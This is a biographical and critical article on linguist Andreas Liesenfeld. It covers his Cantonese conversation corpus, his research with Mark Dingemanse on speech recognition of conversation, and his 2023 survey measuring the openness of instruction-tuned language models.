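# Andreas Liesenfeld: from the study of conversation to measuring openness in generative AI

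## Education and early research on Cantonese conversation in Singapore and Hong Kong

Andreas Liesenfeld is an assistant professor at the Centre for Language Studies of Radboud University in Nijmegen, the Netherlands. He works on the development and assessment of AI technology, and currently focuses mostly on what new language technologies mean for regulation and the economy. He also directs projects on open source generative AI and on AI development in Europe. His university staff profile, *Dr A.M. Liesenfeld (Andreas)*, lists his background as natural language processing (using computers to process human language), field research and macroeconomics.

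The profile gives his title as doctor but not the university that awarded the doctorate, the year or the thesis subject, and it lists no earlier posts. His earlier affiliations come from his papers. *MYCanCor* (2018), which introduced his collection of recorded Cantonese, lists him at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. By September 2019, when *Cantonese turn-initial minimal particles* was published, he had moved to The Hong Kong Polytechnic University, though he still used his Nanyang email address. Liesenfeld, Parti and colleagues (2020) all give the Polytechnic's Department of Chinese and Bilingual Studies as their address in *Predicting gender and age categories in English conversations*, and he was still at the university in July 2021. The 2018 and 2019 papers do not state what position he held at either university, and it is unclear how macroeconomics fits into his background.

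### Reading talk turn by turn

His Cantonese research is based on conversation analysis, which examines recordings of natural talk turn by turn to find out what speakers do with each turn. A turn is one speaker's stretch of talk before another speaker takes over. Levinson (2013) states the premise in *Action formation and ascription*: people use language mainly to perform actions rather than to express propositions. Anyone who wants to respond must first decide what the last speaker was doing, such as asking or complaining. The response shows how they understood the turn, so analysts can use it as evidence instead of guessing what the last speaker had in mind. Conversation analysts call this the next-turn proof procedure.

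Thirteen seconds from one of Liesenfeld's recordings show how much can hang on very small words. A woman is explaining how she met her partner. They had the same band teacher, she says, and the listener comes in with *ngo*, the pitch rising, roughly "oh, I see". She goes on to an exchange between her school and a university. The listener says *aa* with falling pitch. This is a continuer, a small word such as "mmhm" that invites the other speaker to go on, and she does go on: that was where she got to know him. Now the listener says *aa* again, but with rising pitch, and adds "in just a week?" Liesenfeld classes this *aa* as a repair initiator, a word such as "huh?" that signals trouble in hearing or understanding and asks for a fix. The woman nods and confirms that it was a week. (The trouble here looks more like surprise than like a mishearing; his category covers both.)

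### The Malaysia Cantonese Corpus

The recording belongs to the Malaysia Cantonese Corpus, or MYCanCor. A corpus is a collection of recorded or written language, transcribed and organised for research. To Liesenfeld's knowledge, this was the first one for Malaysia's Cantonese speakers. He collected it in 2017, mainly in Ipoh, a city in the state of Perak. Secondary schools there commonly teach in Malay, English or Mandarin, but he observed during his fieldwork that Cantonese was the common language of the city's ethnic Chinese community. The Polytechnic's library record for *MYCanCor* lists the funding source as "Self-funded".

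After several months of fieldwork, he recruited speakers by chain sampling, in which one participant leads the researcher to the next. He started several chains to reach people of different social and educational backgrounds, but he kept no figures on those backgrounds, so nobody can check how well this worked. Participants only had to say that they could hold a conversation in Cantonese and had spent two thirds of their lives in Malaysia. They did not have to read Chinese or belong to a particular ethnic group.

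Anyone who records speech faces what the sociolinguist William Labov called the observer's paradox: the linguist wants to observe how people talk when no linguist is watching. Liesenfeld dealt with this by getting to know the participants a little beforehand, obtaining informed consent from each of them, and leaving before the conversation he wanted to record, though the camera stayed. He also excluded recordings that he had obviously influenced, but he does not report how many.

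He ended up with 56 recordings, each 2 to 40 minutes long, totaling about 20 hours. Most have two to four speakers, who usually already knew one another. The speakers eat dinner at home or noodles at a street stall, sit in cars and buses, get instructions from a manager, or deal with an official at a local government office. Men and women are about equally represented, and 22% of the speakers are over 60. By his estimate, 95% of the utterances are in Cantonese, and English is the language speakers most often mix in. He used one high-definition camera and one directional microphone, so the restaurant recordings include background noise and a few faces are hard to see.

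The transcripts follow the simplest version of CHAT, a plain-text format that Brian MacWhinney described in his work on CHILDES, a child-language database. Each utterance consists of a speaker label followed by a string of Chinese characters. Pauses longer than a tenth of a second split the string, and "xxx" marks speech the transcriber could not make out. Every utterance, including questions, ends in a full stop because the format requires an end mark and Liesenfeld chose to use only one. Malaysian Cantonese speakers proofread all the transcripts. The files lack word boundaries, parts of speech and any systematic record of gesture or intonation. Liesenfeld called them a "modest starting point" to which other researchers could add layers. He soon had to add some himself, because the character for *aa* does not show whether the voice goes up or down.

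Videos of people at dinner can also reveal who the speakers are, so Liesenfeld anonymised the versions meant for other researchers. He removed names, places and other identifying details from the transcripts, altered the sound, for instance by shifting its pitch range, and put the video through irreversible colour and blur filters. This protects the speakers but makes the recordings less useful for research. He suggests, for example, that others could use the video to annotate gaze and facial expression, though blurring presumably removes much of both. The shape of a pitch contour may well survive a shift in range, but anyone checking his later pitch measurements against the edited sound would have to establish that first.

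The files are also hard to obtain. In 2018 Nanyang hosted the corpus and researchers had to request access, "pending license restrictions". On the project's GitHub page, *The Malaysia Cantonese Corpus (MYCanCor)*, Liesenfeld names a CC BY licence, which lets anyone reuse material as long as they credit its maker, but the page marks both the 200-gigabyte download and the transcript-only version "to appear". Some researchers may have received copies by asking him. Years later he measured the same kind of gap between a permissive licence and the files people can actually download in AI models.

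### The 2019 study of turn-initial particles

For the particle study, Liesenfeld searched all 20 hours for the smallest words that can open a turn or stand alone as one. These are single vowels and nasal hums, which Cantonese transcripts usually render as 啊, 嗯, 哦 or 呃. He placed the study in interactional linguistics, which uses much the same methods as conversation analysis, and knew of no earlier work on these words in Cantonese from either field. He annotated 484 instances by hand. For each one, he used the next-turn proof procedure to decide what the speaker had done with it, then transcribed the sound in the International Phonetic Alphabet and traced the pitch. He identified five functions.

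| Function | What the speaker does | Instances | Usual pitch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuer | Invites the other speaker to go on | 318 | Level or falling |
| Turn-management token | Hesitates, shows reluctance or searches for a word | 68 | Level or falling |
| Positive response token | Affirms or agrees | 41 | Level or falling |
| Change-of-state token | Shows that something has just become clear | 30 | Rising |
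| Repair initiator | Signals trouble in hearing, doubt or surprise | 27 | Rising |

Pitch therefore narrows down the possible functions without determining which one applies. When the pitch rises, the vowel largely distinguishes the remaining functions. Speakers tended to use rounded vowels such as *o* and *u* to show that they had understood, and *a*-like vowels to signal trouble. The vowel helps much less when the pitch is level or falling, as it is for the functions that make up 88% of the instances. Speakers used several different vowels, and also *m*, for continuers. They used an even wider range when hesitating, and Liesenfeld concluded that neither pitch nor vowel distinguishes hesitation from the other functions. Positive responses had fewer vowels, but these included the most common vowel among continuers.

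This matters for anyone labelling such words in a large collection, whether for linguistics or to train a dialogue system. Under an existing guideline for Mandarin, annotators infer function directly from sound and pitch. Liesenfeld grants that this often works, and that it would separate the three particles in the story about the partner. But he objects that much the same drawn-out *aa* has different functions in two exchanges. In the first, someone asks whether a woman left her workplace. The listener asks who this is about ("Who, Barley?"), hears *aa*, takes it as a yes, and replies "I don't know". In the second, someone asks who else the group had been talking about, hears *aa*, and repeats the question in fuller words. Nobody in either conversation seems confused. A yes makes sense as an answer to "Barley?" but not to "who else?", so the person who asked the second question hears *aa*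 as "huh?"

Liesenfeld therefore concluded that an annotator needs at least the particle's position in the sequence, its pitch contour and its phonetic form. The two exchanges show that sound cannot always identify a particle's function, but he has no figure for how often it fails. He did not test how well a person or a program would do with sound alone and then with the position added. An annotator who called every particle a continuer would already be right about two times in three. The design is also a little circular. He used the surrounding turns to decide what each particle was doing, so it is not very surprising that function depends on them. He does not report a second annotator's labels to compare with his own.

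Some of the pitch profiles rest on few cases, with 27 for repair initiators and 30 for change-of-state tokens. All come from one corpus and one variety of Cantonese, which differs from Hong Kong Cantonese in intonation and other ways. Liesenfeld expected his findings to apply to other Cantonese-speaking communities, but he did not compare any, and he called the study preliminary. I trust the negative result, that one should not map sound directly onto function, much more than the five profiles.

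### From annotation to software

Liesenfeld wanted early on to build software around the corpus. *Project Notes on building a conversational parser* (Liesenfeld, 2017) describes Cause-Chi, a program meant to find and label causal language in spoken Chinese. He was building it on top of a parser, a program that works out grammatical structure, made for written text. Speech is hard to parse this way because people spread a cause and its effect over several segments of talk, or use an expression of time and leave the listener to infer the causal link. Cause-Chi was still unfinished. Liesenfeld planned to release it in 2018 with the corpus and a small inventory of causal constructions, but his 2018 description of the corpus does not mention the program. His page in the ACL Anthology, an archive of computational linguistics papers, lists no later paper about it, though the page is incomplete (it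 also lacks the particle study).

Liesenfeld's workshop paper of May 2018, *The Use of Janwai in the Management of Disagreement*, deals with how Malaysian speakers use *janwai* (因為), Cantonese for "because", when they disagree. The Polytechnic's research database lists the title and the venue, a workshop on Chinese word meaning in Taiwan, but has no abstract or record of his findings. A study of the Mandarin equivalent suggests what such an analysis can find. In *The interactional functions of yinwei-clauses in Mandarin conversation*, Luo (2015) examined 11 hours of everyday talk and found that speakers mainly used "because" clauses to account for something they had just done, to add background information, or to open a story. A program that treated every "because" as a causal link would misclassify the clauses that open stories.

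In Hong Kong, Liesenfeld turned to a far larger set of conversations, collected by other people. With Gábor Parti, Yu-Yin Hsu and Chu-Ren Huang, he used the SpokenBNC, around 11.4 million words of British English conversation, to study whether a speaker's gender and age category can be predicted from how they talk. They compared speakers' words and phrases, non-lexical features and turn-taking, and identified differences in behaviour between the groups that they intended to use as the basis for prediction. They wrote of what is stereotypical as well as typical, a fair warning that such predictions rest on how groups tend to talk and that a given speaker may talk quite differently.

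The non-lexical features are the link to his earlier work, because linguists often classify particles such as *aa* and *ng* as non-lexical. In Cantonese he had examined such words one at a time. That is hardly possible with 11.4 million words, and a simple count of "mm" mixes continuers with agreement, the same confusion he had warned about in his particle study.

Liesenfeld, Parti and Huang (2021), in *Scikit-talk*, presented an open-source Python toolkit that researchers can use to build and explore large collections of transcribed and annotated conversation. They called it the first of its kind. The user documentation names speech processing and conversational AI as the intended uses. The toolkit was at an early stage when it was released. PyPI's *scikit-talk* (2021), its entry in the index from which Python users install packages, lists only "TODO" under "Features". According to the entry,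 the toolkit has the permissive MIT licence and was first released on 26 July 2021, three days before the conference at which the paper appeared.

The toolkit continued after his time in Hong Kong. The *scikit-talk* entry in Ecosyste.ms' catalogue of scientific software links to code in the GitHub account elpaco-escience, and Radboud University mentions that he develops research software with the Netherlands eScience Center. His main co-author also changed. The papers the Anthology lists from 2022 on are with Mark Dingemanse and cover conversation in many languages.

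## Research on conversation and speech technology with Mark Dingemanse at Radboud

Liesenfeld moved from Hong Kong to Radboud between late July 2021 and March 2022. By then, *Building and curating conversational corpora for diversity-aware language science and technology* (Liesenfeld and Dingemanse, 2022) listed both men at Radboud's Centre for Language Studies. Liesenfeld may well have come as a postdoctoral researcher. In February 2021, Dingemanse's *Job* (2021), a message to a linguists' mailing list, advertised a two-year position for someone who could analyse recorded talk by combining conversation analysis with interactional, comparative and corpus linguistics. The description fits Liesenfeld closely, but it is only a guess that he filled the post. He was an assistant professor by 2024, though Radboud University doesn't say when he started in that role.

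Mark Dingemanse, then an associate professor, had studied African languages before he turned to conversation. According to Radboud University's *Mark Dingemanse appointed Professor of AI*, he finished his doctorate in 2011 with a thesis on ideophones (words whose sound depicts their meaning) in Siwu, a language he studied in Ghana. He then led large comparisons of social interaction around the world. His team received a 2015 Ig Nobel prize, an award for research that makes people laugh and then think, for one of these comparisons, on whether "huh?" is a universal word. He has been a full professor since September 2025, and Radboud University's *Prof. M. Dingemanse (Mark)* lists him as an elected fellow of the Dutch academy of sciences.

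### Elementary Particles of Conversation

The advertised job was part of a project called Elementary Particles of Conversation, which ran from October 2018 to July 2024 on a Vidi grant that the Dutch Research Council had awarded to Dingemanse. According to Radboud University's *Elementary particles of conversation*, the project studied how social interaction shapes language and what small words such as "mmhm", "huh?" and "oh" contribute. Such words occur in one of every seven utterances on average, according to the project's own site, Elementary Particles of Conversation. The team also hoped to help people build better language technology.

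Liesenfeld was one of eight researchers on the project. Judging by his papers, he worked mostly on the recordings and on speech technology. The team also used computational models in which a question like "huh?" lets two people share the work of arriving at a complex meaning. Experimenters often study people alone to keep social interaction from complicating their results. *Beyond single‐mindedness* (2023), a letter by Dingemanse, Liesenfeld and 26 colleagues, explores the more radical view that interaction is part of what makes up cognition, so researchers should also study thinking as something that several minds do together.

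### Making conversations in 67 languages comparable

Liesenfeld had needed months of fieldwork in Malaysia to collect 20 hours of Cantonese. With Dingemanse, he instead gathered existing recordings. Their 2022 collection covers 67 languages from 28 families, with 705 hours of talk, 1.3 million turns and an estimated 8 million words. About three quarters of the corpora come from language documentation projects, and the rest from other archives and platforms.

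They wanted informal, unscripted talk between two or more people, in as many languages as possible. They also preferred corpora that researchers can use for free and that the speakers had consented to. They left out the SpokenBNC, for example, which Liesenfeld had used in Hong Kong. The new work needed the start and end times of each turn, and that corpus does not record them.

Corpora come in many formats, so the two researchers converted everything into one plain table with a row for each turn. Five columns are required: the start time, the end time, the speaker, the words, and a link to the original recording. Any other information in a corpus, such as a translation or parts of speech, goes into extra columns. The researchers kept words like "um" and, where possible, laughs and coughs, because they believed nobody can decide in advance which parts of talk are disposable.

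Liesenfeld and Dingemanse then had to check whether the times were reliable. They measured the interval between the end of one speaker's turn and the start of the next. A positive number is a gap and a negative number an overlap. In ordinary conversation these intervals form a bell-shaped curve centred near zero. If a corpus departs sharply from that curve, the recording may not be a real conversation, or someone may have marked the turns carelessly. The researchers also looked for stretches without any transcription, checked the most frequent words, and inspected sample passages. This is a sensible screen, although a corpus from a community with unusual turn-taking would at first look faulty. The manual inspection that accompanied the plots guards against that error.

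The collection also raised the problem of speakers' privacy, which Liesenfeld had handled in Malaysia by blurring faces and altering voices. Speakers who agreed to have their recordings archived could not foresee every later use of them, including the training of speech software. But the paper cites work by Felix Ameka and Marina Terkourafi, who report that participants in some communities expect researchers to identify them. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse therefore recommend following the wishes of the participants and their communities.

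They released their Python and R scripts for checking corpora, and software is still part of Liesenfeld's job. He belongs to the language technology group at Radboud's Centre for Language and Speech Technology. Radboud University says he works with the Netherlands eScience Center on open source research software for computational linguistics and language processing. Scikit-talk's code is in the GitHub account elpaco-escience, whose name appears to combine those of Dingemanse's project and the eScience Center.

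### Finding small words by their position

In his Cantonese study, Liesenfeld had concluded that an annotator needs to know where a particle occurs in a conversation. At Radboud, he and Dingemanse tested how much they could learn from position alone. They wrote two search patterns that use no dictionary or knowledge of the language.

A likely continuer is a turn that keeps recurring while the other speaker's turns are nearly all different, as when a listener says "mmhm" after each new part of a story. A likely repair initiator is a recurring turn that comes between another turn and a near-copy of it, as when someone asks a question, hears "huh?", and asks it again. The program treats two turns as near-copies if their normalised Levenshtein distance is below 0.20. This distance is the number of single-character edits needed to turn one text into the other, adjusted for length.

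The patterns identified words like "huh?" and "what?" as repair initiators, and a mix of words like "mmhm" and words for "yes" as continuers. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse judged that these candidates agreed quite well with existing descriptions of the languages, and that an hour of conversation could be enough to find the most important ones. They give no error rate, and the repair pattern must miss many cases. For example, the woman in the story about the band teacher confirmed what she had said without repeating her earlier turn, so there was no near-copy for the pattern to find. Because it misses such cases, the pattern is good for discovering which words a language uses for repair but poor for counting how often people use them.

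In a second joint paper, *Bottom-up discovery of structure and variation in response tokens*, Liesenfeld and Dingemanse (2022) applied a related search to response tokens, a broader class that includes "yeah" as well as "mmhm". From corpora of 16 languages, they selected turns that were among the most frequent tenth in each corpus and that the same speaker had used at least twice in a series. They then made a spectrogram of each token, a picture of its frequencies over time, and used a statistical method called UMAP to arrange the spectrograms on a flat map so that similar sounds lay close together.

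Most of the languages had a short nasal form like "mm" and at least one fuller form like "yeah". The maps also showed that spelling can mislead. German *aha* and *mhm* look different on paper but largely overlapped as sounds. Transcribers write one Mandarin token as 嗯, romanised as "en", and a Korean one as "eung", yet speakers often pronounce both as *m*. Anyone comparing the written forms would count a difference between the two languages that may not exist.

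The study has less evidence than its count of 16 languages suggests. Dutch accounts for about 388 of the roughly 637 hours and has 20,140 tokens, while Pite Saami has 86 tokens. Inaccurate timings cut off the Japanese tokens, and the map for Sambas, a language of Borneo, mostly reflected types of background noise, which leaves 14 usable languages. The researchers also removed all tokens that overlapped with other speech, "against our better judgement", because two voices at once would have spoiled the maps. This removed 25 to 45% of the tokens in each corpus. *From sequence to form and function* (Liesenfeld, Rasenberg and Dingemanse, 2023) continued the work on sound and added other channels of communication.

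### Why speech recognition loses these words

Developers train speech recognition software on recordings paired with transcripts. In *Building and curating*, Liesenfeld and Dingemanse compared such recordings with real conversation. Most training sets contain people reading aloud, or formal speech such as parliamentary proceedings. In Hungarian, Dutch and Catalan, the most common length of a recording in Common Voice, a public training set, was 4.6 seconds, while the most common length of a conversational turn was half a second. The difference in averages was smaller, with turns in 22 languages averaging 1.8 seconds and recordings in two other training sets about 3 seconds. The words *verslag* ("report") and *maatregelen* ("measures") were typical of the Dutch training set, while "oh", "uh" and *nee* ("no") were far more common in conversation.

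In the position paper *From text to talk* (2022), Dingemanse and Liesenfeld argued that developers have built language technology around text and monologue, although people learn and use language mainly by talking with one another. A program built this way may handle a speech or an audiobook well but fail when two people talk at a kitchen table. They proposed using conversations in many languages to study, evaluate and design language technology.

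They tested the practical side of this argument with Alianda (Ada) Lopez, a member of the project. In *Evaluation of Automatic Speech Recognition for Conversational Speech* (Lopez, Liesenfeld and Dingemanse, 2022), they ran general-purpose speech recognition software on 140 English telephone calls, 20 Dutch conversations and a few German ones. The automatic transcripts had 37% fewer words than the human transcripts for English, 33% fewer for Dutch and 57% fewer for German.

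To see which words were missing, they scored how characteristic each word was of one kind of transcript compared with the other. Three groups stood out, namely conversational words (including "uhhuh", "mhm" and "huh" in English), reduced forms (such as Dutch *'t* for *het*), and the fragments speakers leave when they break off and correct themselves.

Some of this loss is deliberate. Lopez and colleagues chose a type of software that routinely removes what its makers regard as disfluencies, which suits someone who wants clean meeting minutes. The results therefore do not show how many of the missing words the software could have recognised. The reason for the loss matters little for a program that has to respond to a listener. The team did not calculate the standard measure of error, which made the results hard to compare with other tests.

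### The timing bottleneck

The follow-up, *The timing bottleneck* (Liesenfeld, Lopez and Dingemanse, 2023), did include that measure. It tested five systems: Amazon Transcribe, Google Cloud Speech-to-Text, NVIDIA NeMo, Rev AI and OpenAI's Whisper. The data were about one hour of two-person conversation in each of six languages (English, Spanish, Dutch, French, Korean and Mandarin), with careful human transcripts as the standard.

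The measure is word error rate, which is the number of words that the software replaced, left out or added, divided by the number of words in the human transcript. A commonly cited rate for human transcribers is 5%. The five systems' rates were around 50%, and most did best in English.

Word error rate counts a lost "mmhm" the same as a lost "the", even if the "mmhm" was the listener's whole turn. It also ignores timing, where the systems had a more basic fault. None of them represented overlapping speech, although about half of the turns in the human transcripts began slightly before the previous speaker had finished. The systems transcribed one person speaking after another, and Liesenfeld and colleagues estimated that up to 15% of all speech went missing as a result. Short words are affected most because listeners often say them while the other person is still talking. Three of the systems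 report confidence scores, which were lower for short utterances and where there was more overlap.

For example, a voice assistant might tell a user who is resetting a router to hold the button for ten seconds. It should go on to the next step if the user says "mmhm", and repeat or rephrase the instruction if the user says "huh?". If the transcript drops the word, the dialogue program receives the same empty input in both cases. If it treats silence as permission to continue, it will give step two to a user who hasn't understood step one. Even a perfectly transcribed word can mislead if its timing is missing, because people tend to hear a quick "sure" as willing and a late one as reluctant.

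In the 2023 paper, the researchers measured this kind of damage with a simple program that labels what an utterance does, such as asking a question or giving feedback. They ran it on the human transcripts of the English conversations and on the output of four of the systems. For the eight most frequent labels, they calculated how far each system's count deviated from the count for the human transcripts. The systems' output had too few signs of listening and agreement and too many questions. The researchers also followed two short turns through an eight-second excerpt.

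| System | Average deviation in label counts | What happened to "yeah" | What happened to "pardon?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA NeMo | 27.8% | Merged into the other speaker's turn | Labelled "Other" |
| Amazon Transcribe | 31.4% | Missing | Merged into the other speaker's turn |
| Whisper | 33.8% | Labelled as listener feedback | Labelled as repair |
| Rev AI | 47.4% | Labelled as listener feedback | Merged into the other speaker's turn |

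The last two columns give reason for caution about the percentages. NeMo had the smallest deviation but mishandled both words, while Whisper kept both and led to sensible labels. Eight seconds of audio is too little to show which system is better, but the deviation compares only totals, so a wrong label in one place can offset a missing one in another. The labels used as the standard may also be wrong, since the same crude program assigned them to the human transcripts. Liesenfeld and colleagues present this part as a proof of concept, and it shows that changing only the recognition software can change how a dialogue program labels what people are doing.

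The finding on overlap is the paper's strongest result because it does not depend on how one scores errors. The error rates call for more caution. The recordings varied in quality, and the researchers did not test the same systems on read speech in the same languages, so it is unclear how much of the 50% is due to conversation itself. They also did not measure latency, the delay before a system delivers its text, which they called another formidable bottleneck.

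They recommended that developers train on real conversation and use several measures instead of a single error rate. A Radboud thesis from August 2023, *Can I get uhh a better WER*, took up the second recommendation and proposed a composite score to supplement word error rate.

### Later evidence

All these figures describe software from 2023 or earlier. Newer error rates for spontaneous speech are lower in some cases but still well above 5%. Wepner, in *When does it harm to be incomplete*, cites a 2025 result of 22.79% for Austrian German and calls the automatic transcription of spontaneous conversation "far from being solved". The difference between that figure and the 50% of 2023 does not measure progress, because the languages, recordings and systems differ. Zhang and colleagues, who set out to test companies' systems on a wide range of Dutch speakers, note that researchers still typically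 evaluate such systems on English.

Transcription measures such as word error rate are also of little use for judging full-duplex voice models, which can listen and speak at the same time. Such a model can work directly on sound, so it can react to words that a transcript might leave out. In 2022, Liesenfeld and Dingemanse pointed to an early step in this direction, a system that Nguyen and colleagues had trained on English telephone conversations with less reliance on text. A better test of a full-duplex model would be whether it carries on after "mmhm" and goes back after "huh?", including when the user speaks over it.

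## The 2023 survey of open alternatives to ChatGPT

Within months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, developers had put out text generators that they advertised as open source alternatives. In *Opening up ChatGPT*, Liesenfeld, Lopez and Dingemanse (2023) checked what 15 of these projects shared. Many relied on undocumented data, and few published the data used to train their models to follow instructions.

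### From conversation research to chatbots

The survey appeared in July 2023 at a conference in Eindhoven on conversational user interfaces, which people operate by talking or chatting. Its three authors had already tested speech recognition software together on telephone calls and everyday talk. Dingemanse's Vidi grant also paid for the survey, and the website of the Elementary Particles of Conversation project lists it among the project's selected outcomes.

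The subject was also connected to their earlier work on conversation. In *'Open' alternatives to ChatGPT are on the rise*, a Radboud University announcement published shortly before the conference, the team attributed much of ChatGPT's fluency to the people who rated its answers during training, whose ratings made the model sound more docile and conversational. The team wanted open models partly to study why people so readily believe they are having a real interaction. Feedback data would be useful for that, since it records what the raters rewarded. Liesenfeld and colleagues complained that developers rarely share it, which hampers reproducible research on text generators as conversational interfaces.

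More than two years before writing about ChatGPT on his blog, Dingemanse predicted there that language models would flood the web with plausible-looking "uninformation". In a webinar for the Open Source Initiative, also called *Opening up ChatGPT*, he and Liesenfeld gave the more practical motive that European academia needs open source AI technology. They seem to have started the project within five weeks of ChatGPT's release, since the Opening up ChatGPT repository describes it as "active 2022-2024".

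Liesenfeld does not explain in any of these texts why he took up the subject. In the Radboud announcement he argues only for openness, calling the secrecy around ChatGPT's training "a liability for anyone who wants to better understand such models". He continued to use conversation analysis. In a later conference paper, *Large language models in everyday life*, Dingemanse and Liesenfeld used it to study how people come to treat chatbots as knowledgeable, and how they reword their prompts until they get the answer they want.

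### How an instruction-tuned model is built

Developers first train a base model to predict the next word in a huge amount of text, much of it from the web. This sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. A base model can continue a text but does not reliably do what a user asks, so developers train it further on instruction data, example requests with good answers.

Many developers then add reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare or rate the model's answers, and a second model learns to predict their ratings. The developers then adjust the first model's weights so that its answers get higher predicted ratings.

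Each of these steps uses data and code to produce weights, and a developer can publish any of the three without the others. Someone who has only the final weights can run the model and train it further, but does not get a list of the books and web pages it was trained on, or of the answers that raters preferred.

### What the survey measured

Liesenfeld and colleagues searched academic search engines and code repositories for projects that combined a large language model with RLHF and aimed to be open. They left out systems as proprietary and undocumented as ChatGPT, such as Google's Bard, and products that merely passed requests on to OpenAI, such as Microsoft's Bing. Small and unfinished projects could qualify if they had enough documentation and an open source licence. At least 15 suitable projects had appeared in the previous six months.

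The team assessed each project on 13 features:

| Group | Features |
|---|---|
| Availability | Source code, training data of the base model, weights of the base model, RLHF data, RLHF weights |
| Documentation | Licence, code, architecture, preprint, peer-reviewed paper, data sheet |
| Access methods | Software package, API |

A data sheet is a structured account of how someone put a dataset together. An API lets other programs send requests to the model. The survey leaves out model performance because public leaderboards already covered it.

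The survey marks each feature as open, partial or closed. A project's licence counts as open only if it is a true open source licence that covers the whole system. It counts as partial if it is more restrictive or covers only some parts, and as closed if it is unclear.

### What the projects shared

Two projects backed by larger organisations ranked highest. One was xmtf, from the BigScience workshop, a large scientific collaboration sponsored by the company Hugging Face. It builds on the models BLOOMZ and mT0. BLOOMZ is based on BLOOM, which was trained on almost 500 datasets in 46 spoken and 13 programming languages. The other was Open Assistant, from the organisation LAION, which crowd-sourced and published its own feedback data.

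Many of the others were small projects that offered source code and built on someone else's model. These projects often could not publish the training data because the makers of the base model had never released it. Liesenfeld and colleagues call this the inheritance of undocumented data, and note that much of it came from the web and was of dubious legality. Some projects were little more than wrappers around closed models.

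At most half of the projects shared their RLHF data. This data is expensive to make because people have to write and rate the answers, so withholding it also holds back smaller teams that want to build a competitive model. Some developers avoided the expense by generating the data with an existing model. This still relies indirectly on human work, because the existing model learned from it. Liesenfeld and his co-authors warned that nobody knew what would happen if developers did this at scale.

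None of the 15 systems had a peer-reviewed paper. Most developers had announced their system in a blog post, and only a handful had written a scientific account of it. This finding was soon out of date, because by 2024 BLOOMZ had fully open documentation, which requires a peer-reviewed paper among other things, according to *How Open Are Open Models?*, a summary of the team's results from that year.

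Liesenfeld and colleagues also state that all the projects were significantly more open than ChatGPT. This is true but unsurprising, because their selection criteria excluded anything as closed as ChatGPT.

### Falcon and Baize

A licence conflict involving the Falcon models shows why it matters what went into a model. Baize is a collection of conversations made by having ChatGPT talk to itself, starting from questions people had asked on online knowledge sites. Its makers released it for research only and prohibited commercial use. Liesenfeld and colleagues suspect that such restrictions have to do with the data coming from another company's model.

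The Technology Innovation Institute then used Baize for Falcon, a popular family of models that it advertised as ready for "research and commercial utilization". The survey calls this a direct violation of Baize's terms.

Suppose a company wants to build a product on Falcon. It reads Falcon's own terms, which encourage commercial use, and goes ahead. The prohibition sits one step further back, in the terms of a dataset that the company never downloaded, and it can find out about the problem only because the makers of Falcon said what they had used. Had they kept quiet, the conflict would have been the same but invisible. (The survey does not discuss whether the makers of Baize could enforce their ban.)

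### The case for openness

Liesenfeld and colleagues' main example of the risk of closed models is Codex, an OpenAI model that researchers had been able to use in a free trial version since 2021. OpenAI ended API access to Codex three months after launching ChatGPT, with three days' notice. They write that this undercut the reproducibility of at least 100 research papers. The figure comes from a keyword search in the ACL Anthology, and the same search in Google Scholar gave over 800 results. Neither count separates papers that depended on Codex from those that only mentioned it. Whatever the number, a researcher with a stored copy of the weights could have rerun an old experiment after OpenAI ended access.

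Reproducibility was already poor in AI research. The survey cites a study by Gundersen and Kjensmo, who went through 400 papers and found that only 8% shared their source code.

The authors also favour openness because it allows accountability. Outsiders can look for ethical problems in a dataset only if they can see it, and such checks have sometimes led a dataset's makers to retract it. Students can examine how an open model works, whereas with ChatGPT they can only try out prompts. Dingemanse called ChatGPT, as it was then, "unfit for responsible use in research and teaching".

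The authors concede that open data will not prevent the harm from thoughtless deployment or settle whether developers may copy the whole public web. They claim only that openness makes original research possible and lets outsiders check on developers. They add that people who understand these systems better may want to limit them.

### How far the scores support a ranking

The authors assigned the scores themselves, and the 2023 paper does not report how often two people would independently give the same score. Liesenfeld's Cantonese study had the same weakness, but it is less serious here because readers can check the scores. In the public table that accompanied the paper, every score links to its evidence, and anyone who disagrees can propose a correction through the Opening up ChatGPT repository. The team reviews proposals before accepting them.

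A three-level scale is easy to read but omits detail. A closed mark for a licence can mean either that the developer restricts use or that nobody could work out the terms. A partial mark can mean a mildly restrictive licence for everything or a fully open one for half the system. According to the European Open Source AI Index, the team's later database, even a model with an "open data" mark may lack details that a particular user needs, and openly licensed datasets often contain copyrighted material.

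In the last version of the table, Falcon-40B-instruct has a full mark for its licence, although the survey had used this model family to show how a claim of openness can obscure a legal mess. The mark makes sense for the model's own licence but does not take account of the Baize dataset. In 2025 the European Open Source AI Index explicitly assessed whether approved open source licences cover everything, "including all data sources".

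According to a note on the table, the RLHF category may also refer to other kinds of training for following instructions. BLOOMZ, one of the survey's two best systems, learned from existing tasks that its makers had rewritten as prompts, without any human ratings, so strictly speaking it did not meet the survey's first entry requirement.

Adding up the marks can also hide large differences in openness. The table gives one point for open, half a point for partial and nothing for closed, and all features count equally. On the 13 features of 2023, a project that withheld all its training data but was otherwise perfect would score 11, the same as a project that published everything except a preprint and a peer-reviewed paper. The second project would be far more open to someone who wants to know what a model learned from.

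Something similar happened in the table itself, which eventually had 14 features. Open Assistant and OpenChat 3.5 7B both ended up with 9.5 points. Open Assistant had full marks for both sets of training data, while OpenChat had none for either but scored higher on other features, including its papers. Counting the two data features double would put Open Assistant two points ahead.

There is no agreed set of weights that would fix this. Mozilla's *Technical Readout Columbia Convening on Openness and AI* reports that the presumed benefits of releasing one part of a system over another do not always hold. Its example is a model trained on fraudulent data. The effect of that data is often difficult to remove.

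The order of models far apart in the table is much more reliable. BLOOMZ had 12 points and Meta's Llama 2 Chat had 3, and BLOOMZ did at least as well on every feature, so no weighting of the features could put Llama 2 Chat ahead. A gap of half a point in the middle of the table means very little. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse said in their webinar that people choosing a model could also look at the marks individually, and that seems better for most decisions.

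### The live table

New models came out every month, so the paper could only be a snapshot. The team therefore put the table online in July 2023 and kept updating it. Dingemanse and Liesenfeld (2025) report that it soon covered more than 50 models from over 25 providers, and they call it the first global openness index for instruction-tuned language models.

The information on each project was in a plain text file that outsiders could edit and send back, but few seem to have done so. Contributors were asked to start by making their own copy of the repository, and a version of Opening up ChatGPT's GitHub page *Open Source Generative AI*, last updated in August 2024, shows only seven copies and 26 unresolved issues. The team presumably did most of the work of keeping up with the developers.

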